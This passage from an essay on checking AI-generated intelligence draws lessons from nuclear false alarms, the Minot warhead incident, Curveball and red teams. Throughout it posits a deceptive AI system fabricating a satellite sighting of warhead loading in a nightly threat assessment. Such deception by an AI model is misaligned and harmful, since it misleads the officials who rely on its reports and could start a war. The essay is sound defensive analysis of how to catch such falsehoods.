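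Time pressure makes double checks less reliable. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, researchers observed 29 errors that nurses could have caught at the double check, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the two nurses checked the step that was wrong and missed the mistake. Government advisers with 48 hours have more time than an emergency team, but they also have far more to check.

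The review *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions and heavy workloads among the main barriers to double-checking. Nurses are also less likely to double-check when they think the risk is low. Analysts could easily come to think the risk is low with an AI system that has been right every night for a year.

### Nuclear warheads at Minot

On 30 August 2007, a US bomber carried six nuclear warheads without authorisation from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. The crew thought the cruise missiles on board had no warheads inside. Staff at Minot had replaced one rack of six missiles in the plan with another, but the daily work documents still listed the original rack, which nobody had prepared for the flight.

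The crew that opened the storage shelter should have caught the mistake. *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, describes four checks before take-off. The shelter crew had to verify what was inside every missile, and then the towing crew, the crew chief at the aircraft and the aircrew each had to verify it again. The shelter crew did its check improperly, and the others did not follow the procedure.

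Major General Douglas Raaberg, who investigated the incident for the Air Force, explains in *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* that the first two people to enter the shelter together had to shine a flashlight through a small window in each missile and read the label. He found that the crew had the shelter open for only 22 minutes, which was too short to check everything in it. One sergeant testified that he had not seen anyone inspect the rack, so he asked a colleague whether it was "good to go", and the colleague said yes. At the aircraft the next morning, the navigator checked one missile, on the other rack, which had no warheads.

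While the crew was at the shelters, a worker in another shop phoned a colleague to warn him that the rack had not been prepared in her shop and was not ready. When he could not find the rack on a schedule, he called the crew, and a crew member told him he was looking at the wrong one. He then found the rack on another schedule and in notes on a whiteboard. The two seemed to confirm each other, so he took no further action, but both contained the same planning mistake. Raaberg had no doubt that the woman would have stopped the operation if the colleague had called her back.

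A false AI summary could have much the same effect as the wrong schedule had at Minot, though no machine deceived anyone there. Once everyone believes that the missiles are harmless, reading the labels seems like a formality. Some crews told the Defense Science Board that they did not think "verify" required them to look at the payload.

The incident is also evidence that simple checks can work. The crew that met the aircraft at Barksdale followed the procedure and found the warheads. Any of the groups at Minot could have found them the same way. In the false-warning example, looking for the satellite image could be just as decisive, but someone would have to do it before the order was given.

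### Calculating the effect of dependence

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear power plants have a standard way to account for such linked failures. It comes from the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), a US government publication also known as NUREG/CR-1278. The handbook uses five levels of *dependence between checks*, which is the degree to which one check is more likely to fail when another has failed.

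Let *k* be the share of errors that the second checker would miss when working independently. Each level has a formula for the probability that she misses an error the first checker missed. The two right-hand columns assume that each checker alone would miss 10% of errors.

| Dependence | Probability that the second checker also misses | With *k* = 10% | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 10% | 1% |
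| Low | (1 + 19*k*)/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*k*)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + *k*)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Under high dependence, the second checker misses (1 + 0.1)/2 = 55% of the errors that got past the first. The first misses 10% of all errors, so both miss 0.1 × 0.55 = 5.5%. Under complete dependence, the second checker catches none of the errors that the first missed.

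Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five formulas are versions of one:

$$P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first missed}) = a + (1-a)k$$

Here *a* is the degree of dependence, which is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. One way to read the formula is that the second checker repeats the first checker's mistake in a fraction *a* of cases and judges independently in the rest.

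A rough calculation with hospital figures suggests that *a* is high. The survey *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications after a single check and 2.12 after a double check. If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the errors that got past one nurse also got past a second. If a nurse working independently would miss 10% of errors, *a* is (0.71 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 68%, which is between high and complete dependence.

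Dependence matters even more when there are several checks. If four groups each missed 10% of errors independently, all four would miss one error in 10,000. With high dependence between each check and the next, they would all miss one in 60. Five highly dependent checkers would together miss about 0.9% of errors, only slightly less than the 1% that two independent checkers would miss. For the weaker checks in the previous section, which each catch 30% of falsehoods, high dependence would lower the combined catch rate of five checks from 83% to 63%.

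The formulas are useful for comparisons like these, but the values of *a* have little basis. Yang and Park write that the handbook assigned them without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them when better data became available. Engineers have used the original values for over four decades.

Yang and Park made a first attempt to estimate *a* from experiments in which students operated a simulated nuclear reactor. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions were between 20% and 100%. Each estimate is based on only one or two double failures in 12 to 16 trials, and all eight pairs had at least one double failure, so the estimates are probably too high. The data also cover two actions by the same participant, not one person checking another.

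In their preliminary analysis, dependence was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions involved different areas of the control display. This suggests that two analysts may also make fewer of the same mistakes if they read different pages.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Having people judge a case before they learn what the AI concluded is one way to avoid priming them. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie, also without the AI's advice.

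The researchers compared this with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They took ten existing datasets, with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, and calculated what would have happened if different people had been paired under the new procedure. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again.

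The tiebreaker procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. But this gain came from the 77% of cases in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than people with AI advice and 17 points less accurate than people without AI. In disputes where the AI was wrong, tiebreakers rejected its answer only 47% of the time, whereas people kept their own correct judgement 80% of the time when wrong advice contradicted it.

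Part of the explanation is that the procedure gives the AI a vote, so when the AI is wrong, both people have to be right to outvote it. If each person is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the procedure reaches the right answer in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the cases that the AI gets wrong, while one person alone would reach it in 90%. In the real data, people's mistakes also tended to coincide with the AI's, probably because some cases are hard for everyone. Keeping two judges apart prevents them from influencing each other, but it does not remove this dependence.

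To catch deception, a check has to work when the AI is wrong, so it would be better to keep the separate judgements and drop the vote. An analyst would record her own view first, and any conflict with the AI would send both her and her superiors back to the sources. Under the same assumptions, a falsehood would then get past her 10% of the time, instead of 19% with the tiebreaker. This would add a lot of work, since people and AI systems disagreed in about a third of the cases in the study. That may be too much for every nightly assessment, but it is justified when a mistake could start a war.

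Unlike the students in Skitka's experiments, people in the study's datasets were generally too reluctant to follow the AI. When they disagreed with it and it was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. This is possibly because they had their own opinion to defend, while Skitka's students were busy steering and could rely on the aid to monitor for them. If so, writing down a judgement first would help by keeping it independent and making the analyst less willing to abandon it. Newer experiments on reliance on chatbots are also relevant, since a chatbot can generate counterarguments.

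The idea is harder to apply to the nightly assessment than to diagnosing a photograph. The analyst can't read thousands of items every evening, but she could read a sample and write down how likely she thinks an attack is before opening the AI's summary. If the AI suddenly claimed that an attack was very likely within 48 hours, the claim would then stand out. But her sample would also include the genuine missile movements, and she might honestly reach the same alarming conclusion as the AI. To find out that nobody has seen crews loading warheads, she would have to ask for the image itself or get information that had not passed through the AI system.

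## Independent sources of intelligence and warning

A second analyst who rereads the AI's summary can't tell whether crews are really loading warheads, because the summary reads the same either way. An ally's satellite can help, because its pictures depend on what the crews are doing and not on what the AI wrote.

How much the satellite helps depends on how often it would detect real loading and how often it would give a false alarm. Suppose the government thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false. If crews are loading warheads, the satellite has an 80% chance of detecting it. If they aren't, it has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating that they are. When the satellite detects nothing, the probability that the claim is true falls from 50% to 17%:

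$$\frac{0.2}{0.2+0.95}\approx 0.17$$

When it does detect loading, the probability rises to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.05), or 94%.

An informant in the neighbour's army may be just as independent of the AI system but know much less. If he would hear about the loading only 10% of the time and wrongly report it 5% of the time, his silence lowers the probability of loading only from 50% to 49%. To expose a falsehood, a second source therefore has to be both independent and accurate enough that its silence is useful evidence. American missile warning in the Cold War had such sources, while American intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion mostly lacked them.

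### Confirmation by two kinds of sensor

The American warning system relied on satellites that detect the heat of a burning rocket motor and on ground radars that track the missile. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, calls this "dual phenomenology", meaning detection through two different physical effects. The satellites should detect a launch almost at once. Radar should pick up a submarine-launched missile within minutes and an intercontinental missile several minutes after launch. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine can take less, so waiting for the radar leaves less time to decide.

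The cross-check works because the same accident rarely causes a false alarm in both kinds of sensor. Various things in the atmosphere and on the ground look like a rocket motor in infrared, but they don't fly along a missile's path. Radars have false alarms from other causes. In 1960, a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. On 3 October 1979, one of three radars on the West Coast indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land off Oregon, according to Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), sent to the White House that day. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling out of orbit.

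Two sensors can confirm that a missile is flying, but not why it was launched. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines as part of troop training, and the flight path of one seemed to point at the United States. The missile was real, so better sensors alone would not have shown why it was launched. The nightly assessment has the same problem. An ally's satellite would correctly confirm that the neighbour has moved its missile units, but a nervous adviser might take that as confirmation of the whole assessment.

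The staff who watched these sensors also had far more practice with false information than an analyst using a mostly honest AI system would. When data looked odd, duty officers at the main command posts held a "missile display conference". Hart and Goldwater count 1,622 such conferences in 1979, more than four a day, including 78 about a possible threat to North America. Such staff expect an alarm to be false, so the prevalence effect is less of a problem for them.

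If a threat still seemed possible, more senior officers joined a "threat assessment conference". The last step was a "missile attack conference", which included the president. Nobody had called one as of October 1980.

### The false alarm of November 1979

NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, analysed the sensor data in Colorado and sent the results to three other command posts. One belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, and another was in the Pentagon. The satellites and the newer radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles also sent their data to all four posts without routing it through NORAD's computers.

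On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack got into NORAD's live system during a test, and screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a massive attack. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that the display had the features of an all-out strike on American command centres, bombers and missiles, and did not look like a local fault. But the screens agreed only because the same computer fed them all. Similarly, if three advisers read the same AI summary, their agreement does not independently confirm it.

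Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation of the false alarm to President Carter. Brown wrote that within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed things that did not fit a real attack, partly because they had direct links from the sensors. The satellites and radars were working normally. The satellites had detected no launches, and the radars had detected no missiles from submarines, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. If that many missiles had been in the air, working sensors would almost certainly have detected some of them, so the lack of detections was close to proof that the attack was not real.

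According to Brown, officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes, and the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) gave NATO allies the same figure. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* and another National Security Archive posting both give eight minutes, and the posting adds that the screens showed 1,400 missiles. The accounts may differ because they define the end of the alarm differently, but either figure is only a small part of an intercontinental missile's flight time.

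By then ten fighter aircraft had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president. Accounts of what the nuclear forces did differ. Brown told Carter that none of them had gone to a higher state of alert. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews receiving the warning, strapping themselves into their chairs and preparing to launch. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Crews could have received a warning and got ready without a formal change in their alert level, which would reconcile Brown's account with that of Forden and colleagues. But Brown was also drafting reassuring points for Congress and the press, so his account isn't neutral.

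The staff caught the error but never fully understood it. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his investigators could not reproduce the exact failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request failed for lack of money.

### The false alarms of June 1980

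The next alarms came from a communications device. To show that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. The first false display, on 28 May, lasted six seconds and nobody acted on it. The one on 3 June escalated much further. The timeline below comes mostly from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another of Brown's memos to Carter.

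| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles, and soon 200 |
| Less than 2 | SAC sends its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles from the radars that watch for intercontinental attacks |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen begins to show 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 more that have supposedly already landed |
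| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

SAC phoned NORAD soon after the first missiles appeared on its display, and NORAD's staff had no sign of any launch. Their own screen got its data by another route and never showed the false numbers. They also could not see what their system was sending to everyone else.

Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. Hart and Goldwater give three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different posts had different numbers on their screens. Only the first, checking against the sensors, would help much against a deceptive AI system. A broken chip produces nonsense, but a language model that invents a satellite image usually describes it in a way that fits the rest of the report, and everyone would receive the same description.

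Parts of the response continued after officers knew the alarm was false. The Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference automatically led Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that nothing was happening, and stayed in the air for several hours.

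The false numbers came back on 6 June, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault. A software change made after the first alarm should have identified them, but it didn't immediately, and SAC's crews started their engines again during an alert that lasted 17 minutes.

One of these false alarms nearly reached the president, according to an undated story from Robert Gates, a former member of the National Security Council staff. Gates wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, woke at three in the morning to a call from his assistant, William Odom, about 250 incoming missiles. In a second call, the number was 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski meant to phone Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive placed the story in November 1979, which fits Gates's explanation that the cause was a misplaced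 exercise tape. Kimball places it on 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, since that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, Odom listened to the conference call that night, and the faulty chip produced numbers like 2,200.

Hart and Goldwater deny that the June alarms brought the United States close to nuclear war. Starting bomber engines protects the aircraft without launching them. But according to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis. This concern also weakens the comparison with the nightly assessment, because the sensors contradicted the computer on quiet days, whereas the neighbour in the example has really moved its missiles.

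Afterwards, the military changed how it used NORAD's data. The line-check message no longer had the same format as an attack warning, and NORAD's staff got a display of what they were sending. SAC's duty officer had previously been under orders to alert the bomber force after any indication of an attack. The new orders required him, in most conditions, to first compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. NORAD also built a separate site for testing software, which the GAO, Congress's audit office, expected to prevent a repeat of the 1979 error (*NORAD's Missile Warning System*, 1981).

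False alarms were still occurring in the mid-1980s, after those changes, according to the GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*. But the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair found that failures after 1980 did not trigger alert measures, which is the result that the comparison with direct sensor data should produce. An institution that can't make its AI system reliable could still copy this rule by requiring someone to look at the original image before the system's assessment leads to any military step.

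In June 1980, Brown also worried that people who had seen repeated false alarms might ignore a real one. A second source helps with this too, because it gives officers a reason to reject a particular warning without distrusting all of them.

### Petrov's judgement in 1983

Satellites can expose false alarms, but they can also cause them. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* compares four nuclear false alarms and finds that in the three American cases, officers decided not to respond because space-based sensors showed no sign of a massive attack. In the fourth, the alarm came from satellites that registered reflected sunlight as missile flames.

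During the Soviet alarm of September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, had indications that five American intercontinental missiles were on their way and would explode within perhaps 20 minutes. He had little to check these indications against. He reasoned that a real American attack would be much larger, because five missiles would provoke retaliation without seriously damaging the Soviet nuclear forces, and he chose not to report an attack that called for a response. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits his instinct more than any formal procedure.

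Petrov compared the warning with what he already knew about nuclear strategy. That can work when no second source is available in time, but it depends on who is on duty. As Brookings points out, another officer might have concluded that five missiles were an attempt to kill the Soviet leadership. Petrov's reasoning would also have failed against the November 1979 display, which showed the kind of attack he thought the Americans would launch.

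Most false sentences in an intelligence report would resemble the 1979 display more than Petrov's five missiles. After missile units have left their bases, an adviser would expect to read that crews are loading warheads. If he checks that claim only against his own expectations, he'll probably believe it more firmly.

### Curveball and the appearance of confirmation

American intelligence agencies made that mistake over Iraq. In October 2002, a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most authoritative joint assessment, concluded that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile facilities to produce them. The claim about production rested mainly on one man, a former Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball. Wald (2006), in *Analysts and Policymakers*, describes the case from her time on the WMD (weapons of mass destruction) Commission, a presidential inquiry.

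The foreign intelligence service that held Curveball relayed more than 100 of his reports but would not let American officers interview him. Some CIA officials were uneasy about him early on because his reports contradicted each other and other information, but they could not question him about the contradictions.

From a distance, Curveball's hundred reports looked like much broader evidence than one man's word. A second human source appeared to confirm his story, but that source was also a fabricator, and his reports stayed in circulation by mistake. *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (Jervis, 2006), a review of the official inquiries, describes another apparent confirmation. While the agencies were writing the estimate, a very well-placed source sent reports that seemed to support it. The reports were so sensitive that the analysts never saw them and could not test them. But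 the officials in charge and the top policymakers did see them, and became more confident.

Even the satellite images gave less independent evidence than they seemed to. Analysts noticed more activity at suspected chemical weapons sites, but Wald writes that at least part of the apparent increase probably came from photographing the sites more often. The agencies' suspicion had affected how they collected the evidence that then appeared to support it.

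Doubts about Curveball did not spread as widely as his reports. Wald blames poor communication about how serious the doubts were, both inside the CIA and between the CIA and the Defense Department's intelligence staff. Jervis notes that the CIA's operations directorate, which handles human sources, apparently expressed scepticism in December 2002. That was two months after the estimate but before Secretary of State Colin Powell used the claim at the United Nations shortly before the war. The public version of the estimate also left out 15 of the original 40 caveats. After the invasion, American officers finally interviewed Curveball and concluded that he had made the story up.

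Analysts did have some independent evidence about Iraq's weapons. For example, United Nations inspectors had looked for a revived nuclear programme over four years and found none. But the analysts were sure that Saddam Hussein was hiding his weapons, so they did not treat the lack of evidence as a reason for doubt. Wald describes this as switching the burden of proof, so that analysts wanted positive proof that the weapons did not exist. The inspectors' failure to find anything was easy to explain away, because nobody could rely on them to find secret laboratories the way an officer in 1979 could rely on satellites to detect 200 missiles.

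The invented satellite check in the nightly assessment is easier to expose than Curveball was, as long as the government still controls the original archive and someone asks for the image. If the system had instead misreported an allied service's informant, an officer who asked would be in the CIA's position, working from a summary of someone else's account of what the informant said.

### What the inquiries found and what changed

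The WMD Commission called US intelligence agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. It faulted them for letting a reasonable suspicion that Saddam had kept some weapons become near-certainty, and for failing to tell policymakers how little evidence they had (Colby and Baker, 2014, *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*). The Commission found no evidence of political pressure on the agencies' judgements, though its mandate did not cover how policymakers had used those judgements.

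Jervis thinks that political bias and hindsight marred the inquiries. Once readers know that Curveball lied, every early doubt about him looks like a warning competent people would have acted on. To show that a weakness caused the failure, investigators would also have to examine cases the agencies got right. If analysts in those cases relied just as heavily on sources they could not question, that habit alone can't explain the failure over Iraq. Jervis complains that the inquiries never made such comparisons. But he agrees with much of their diagnosis: the analysts favoured evidence that fitted their beliefs, ignored negative evidence and did not test alternative explanations.

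This matters for predicting whether a better check would have prevented the mistake. Wald argues that if the estimate had admitted how thin the evidence was, "we might be in a different place today". Jervis is more pessimistic and says many of the inquiries' recommendations would not have changed the outcome. Removing Curveball would have taken away most of the evidence for mobile biological weapons facilities, but not the belief that Saddam was hiding something, which rested on his past use of chemical weapons and his refusal to cooperate with inspectors.

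The Commission made 74 recommendations in 2005, and President George W. Bush endorsed 70 of them within months. The most relevant recommendation for validating sources was that agencies share information better. Analysts were supposed to judge sources' credibility, but the agencies that ran the sources often withheld details the analysts needed, partly to protect the sources' lives. The Commission also wanted "mission managers" to oversee both the collection and analysis of intelligence on a subject such as North Korea, so they could see when several reports came from the same source. Other changes encouraged analysts to consider alternative explanations.

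Colby and Baker conclude that the Commission had considerable influence, since the new Director of National Intelligence tried to carry out its reforms and several of its staff took senior posts. Baker had been the Commission's general counsel, so he was partly judging his own work. They also judge influence by how many recommendations officials adopted, not by whether officials became better at detecting fabricators, which would be hard to measure because an agency can count only the fabricators it has exposed. By contrast, NORAD could at least see after 1980 whether a false number on a screen still sent crews to their bombers.

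Jervis called the prospects for adequate reform "dim" in 2006, and the evidence since then doesn't settle whether he was right. An institution that relies on AI would be unwise to assume that the Iraq reforms have solved the problem of untested sources.

### The effective number of sources

A standard statistical formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of extra sources. Suppose *n* sources each estimate the same quantity, such as the number of missiles that have left their bases. Their errors all have the same variance σ², and *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two sources. The variance of their average is then

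$$\frac{\sigma^2\,(1+(n-1)r)}{n}$$

The average of *k* fully independent sources would have a variance of σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives the effective number of sources:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With four sources and *r* = 0.6, the effective number of independent sources is 4/(1 + 3 × 0.6) = 4/2.8, or about 1.4. The government has four reports but little more information than one independent source would provide.

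| Correlation of errors (*r*) | 2 sources | 4 sources | 10 sources | Upper limit, however many sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 10 | None |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The effective number of sources has an upper limit of 1/*r*. At *r* = 0.6, even a thousand sources are worth less than two independent ones. Curveball's hundred reports are an extreme case. Their effective number was about one, because if he was lying about the facilities, all his reports about them were false.

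Different agencies and countries can make highly correlated errors too. France's President Chirac, one of the few leaders to doubt the case against Iraq, said that intelligence services "intoxicate each other", according to a memoir by the weapons inspector Hans Blix that Jervis cites. The US estimate used phrases such as "most agencies believe", which made the agreement look more impressive than it was. Wald points out that the agencies that dissented on particular questions were often the most expert. The estimate's main evidence of a nuclear programme was Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes, which the Energy Department doubted were for enriching uranium. The department still went along with the conclusion that the programme had restarted, so its vote was not independent support.

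The formula also shows that a new source helps more when its errors are independent of those of the existing sources. Adding a fifth source of the same kind to the four at *r* = 0.6 raises the effective number from 1.43 to 1.47. Adding an independent one raises it to 2.43 if analysts give the new source the extra weight it deserves, but only to 2.05 if they average all five equally. "One agency, one vote", the practice that Wald questions, wastes part of the value of an independent opinion in the same way.

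These numbers are only a guide, because nobody has measured *r* for a government's intelligence sources and it probably varies by subject. The formula also assumes that every source is equally accurate and that the answer is a quantity. In 1979, the satellites were worth more than the formula implies because their data could contradict the display, and nobody needed to average the two. Even so, the formula shows why it is useful for an official to ask how many of the four reports supporting a claim would still exist if one person or machine had been wrong.

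If a single AI model summarises the satellite images, the intercepted messages and the informants' reports, one fault in the model can put the same falsehood into all three summaries. The streams may be independent when they arrive, but *r* can be close to 1 by the time the head of government reads the summaries. The command posts avoided this in 1979 and 1980 because they also received sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment.

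## Devil's advocates and red teams

An official who sees only the AI's summaries can't recover the independence of the original sources, but she can still ask whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. Devil's advocates and red teams mostly ask this same question. In the false-warning example, a red team can challenge the analyst's report at step 3 or the AI system itself, and a devil's advocate argues with the government's advisers at step 4.

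The devil's advocate could point out that most exercises end without a war, and that a government that fears an attack may move its missiles out of their bases to protect them. But he would probably accept that crews are loading warheads, because the report presents this as something satellites saw, and argue that the neighbour is bluffing. Suppose the advisers put the chance of an attack at 80% if crews are loading warheads and 10% if they aren't. A persuasive devil's advocate might lower their estimate from 80% to 60%. If he asked for the image and learnt that there wasn't one, their estimate would fall most of the way to 10%.

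Devil's advocates and red teams both test the reasoning from evidence to conclusion, and they will usually miss fabricated evidence unless someone tells them to question the data as well. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, describes red teaming as an audit of the assumptions behind a plan. She served on the red team of US Central Command, which plans operations in the Middle East. She contrasts this with wargaming, which tests a plan against an enemy's possible moves. A plan can do well in a wargame and still depend on a false assumption, for instance about how well an ally's army will fight. A red team working in Gerber's way would at least list the loading of warheads as a claim that the whole warning depends on, and someone might then ask where the claim came from.

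### Colby's challenge mechanism

American intelligence agencies considered making this kind of dissent permanent after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. They had seen the military build-up but explained it as an exercise or a precaution against an Israeli attack. Two days before the war, a joint report said major fighting was unlikely. A bulletin dated the day of the attack said a war would be suicidal for Syria's president.

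About a month after becoming director of the CIA, William Colby wrote to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, that the intelligence agencies had to build "an automatic challenge" to the consensus into their analysis. His staff wrote in a memo that everyone wanted a challenge mechanism but would quarrel about the details.

In January 1974, General Daniel Graham, one of Colby's deputies, reported that a member of his staff had played devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Graham also suggested adding a dissent, clearly labelled as artificial, to national estimates that passed unanimously year after year. In November, Colby's staff finished a longer proposal after interviewing current and former managers of analysis, most of whom opposed a permanent devil's advocate.

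Some said dissent on demand would be artificial. They argued that everyone knows the advocate is playing a role, and that this drives him to take more and more extreme positions. Others pointed out that papers for the National Security Council often had very tight deadlines. One senior officer asked what policymakers should do with a contrary view that the agencies had no reason to think correct. George Carver, who supervised the officers responsible for national estimates, thought such a view would confuse policymakers. In a memo titled "Devilish Advocacy", he added that majorities are sometimes wrong but that it would be rash to assume they always are.

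Carver's objection is fair if the devil's advocate sends policymakers a rival conclusion. It has less force if the challenge goes to the analysts, as Richard Shryock, who headed the division that wrote the proposal, intended. He wanted it to remind them that they might have overlooked or suppressed something important. The challenger would not need to know more than the analysts, as long as he did not share their preconceptions.

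The proposal's options ranged from a single temporary challenger to an office as large as the one Carver ran. According to the proposal, managers were readiest to accept the options least likely to have any real effect. In February 1975, Graham's successor, General Samuel Wilson, sent Colby a compromise under which Carver would appoint a senior officer as devil's advocate when a paper was unusually important, clearly controversial, or likely to do serious damage if it was wrong. No known record shows that Colby made a decision.

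Wilson's rule would have covered the warning in the example, since a mistake could start a war. But the managers were right about deadlines. If an attack seems likely within 48 hours, there is hardly time to choose a senior officer, let him read the evidence and hear his case, so a devil's advocate for that kind of decision has to be appointed in advance.

### Team B

Colby also put off a request from President Ford's outside advisers on intelligence, who wanted a second opinion on Soviet strategic weapons. His successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to it in 1976. The exercise became the best-known American experiment in organised disagreement. Team A consisted of government analysts, and Team B of academics, retired officers and other outsiders. Both worked from the same classified data, and supporters hoped that the argument between them would produce a more accurate estimate. *Team B Intelligence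 Coups* (Mitchell, 2006) examines why the exercise went wrong.

Team B concluded that the agencies had consistently underestimated the Soviet threat. It relied less on hard evidence of what Soviet forces could do and more on its reading of what Soviet leaders intended. For example, it predicted that the Soviet Union would probably have around 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was 235. It also found no evidence of a Soviet system that could detect submarines without using sound, but still suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one.

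Mitchell blames the way the teams argued. Team B's members were mostly military hard-liners, some of them famous, and a CIA official recalled that they ridiculed the mid-level analysts. Stansfield Turner, who later became CIA director, thought the analysts took more extreme positions in self-defence. Members of Team B also leaked secret material to the press before the exercise ended. Many of Mitchell's witnesses came from the CIA, whose work Team B was attacking, so they are not neutral, but the bomber figures support them.

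Organised dissent can therefore make a government more alarmed or more careful, depending on who dissents. A Team B of hawks reviewing the nightly assessment would have no reason to doubt the sentence about warheads and might complain that the rest of the report was too cautious. In 1976 both teams received the same data, so neither was well placed to discover a false item in it.

The format did have some success. The exercise had three parts, and the notorious Team B handled only the one on Soviet objectives. Two other outside teams studied missile accuracy and air defences, and they worked constructively with the government's analysts, without publicity. This may be because technical questions, such as whether a satellite took a particular picture, leave less room for ideology.

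### From the Red Cell to written standards

The United States created a permanent unit only after another intelligence failure. Two days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, CIA director George Tenet ordered the creation of a "red cell" to think unconventionally about any subject. The unit wrote its memos to provoke thought and did not present them as authoritative. The Defense Intelligence Agency also set up a devil's advocate.

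In 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which required the new Director of National Intelligence to have alternative analysis done on the agencies' conclusions. The WMD Commission, which had studied the agencies' reliance on Curveball, went further in 2005 and recommended contrarian groups that were "licensed to be troublesome". With Team B in mind, it added that these groups should not always take the harder line.

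In 2007, a directive on analytic standards, ICD 203, required analysts to include alternatives where appropriate. According to Gerber, a 2015 revision also required them to identify their core assumptions and record why they had set the alternatives aside. This rule doesn't depend on anyone being willing to play devil's advocate, and it leaves a written record that later readers can question. But an analyst can obey it without doubting any of the evidence. For example, the paragraph on alternatives in the nightly assessment might say that the neighbour could be loading warheads as a bluff, without questioning whether it is loading them at all.

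Gerber's experience shows that a red team can be right without changing the plans. In 2013, Central Command's plans assumed that Afghan forces would hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. Her team argued that both assumptions might be wrong. The Taliban took Afghanistan in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until the end of 2024. The planners had acknowledged the red team's scenarios, but nobody had required them to plan for those scenarios or present them to the commander.

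The red team turned out to be right in both of her examples, and a fair assessment would also need cases in which it doubted a sound plan. Still, her diagnosis fits the idea of a heeded catch. She wants commanders to receive the red team's findings as a required part of a decision, and planners to write down their reasons for rejecting them. But the US Army closed its red-team school in 2021, and many commands kept only cells that imitate an adversary.

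### Israel's devil's advocate office

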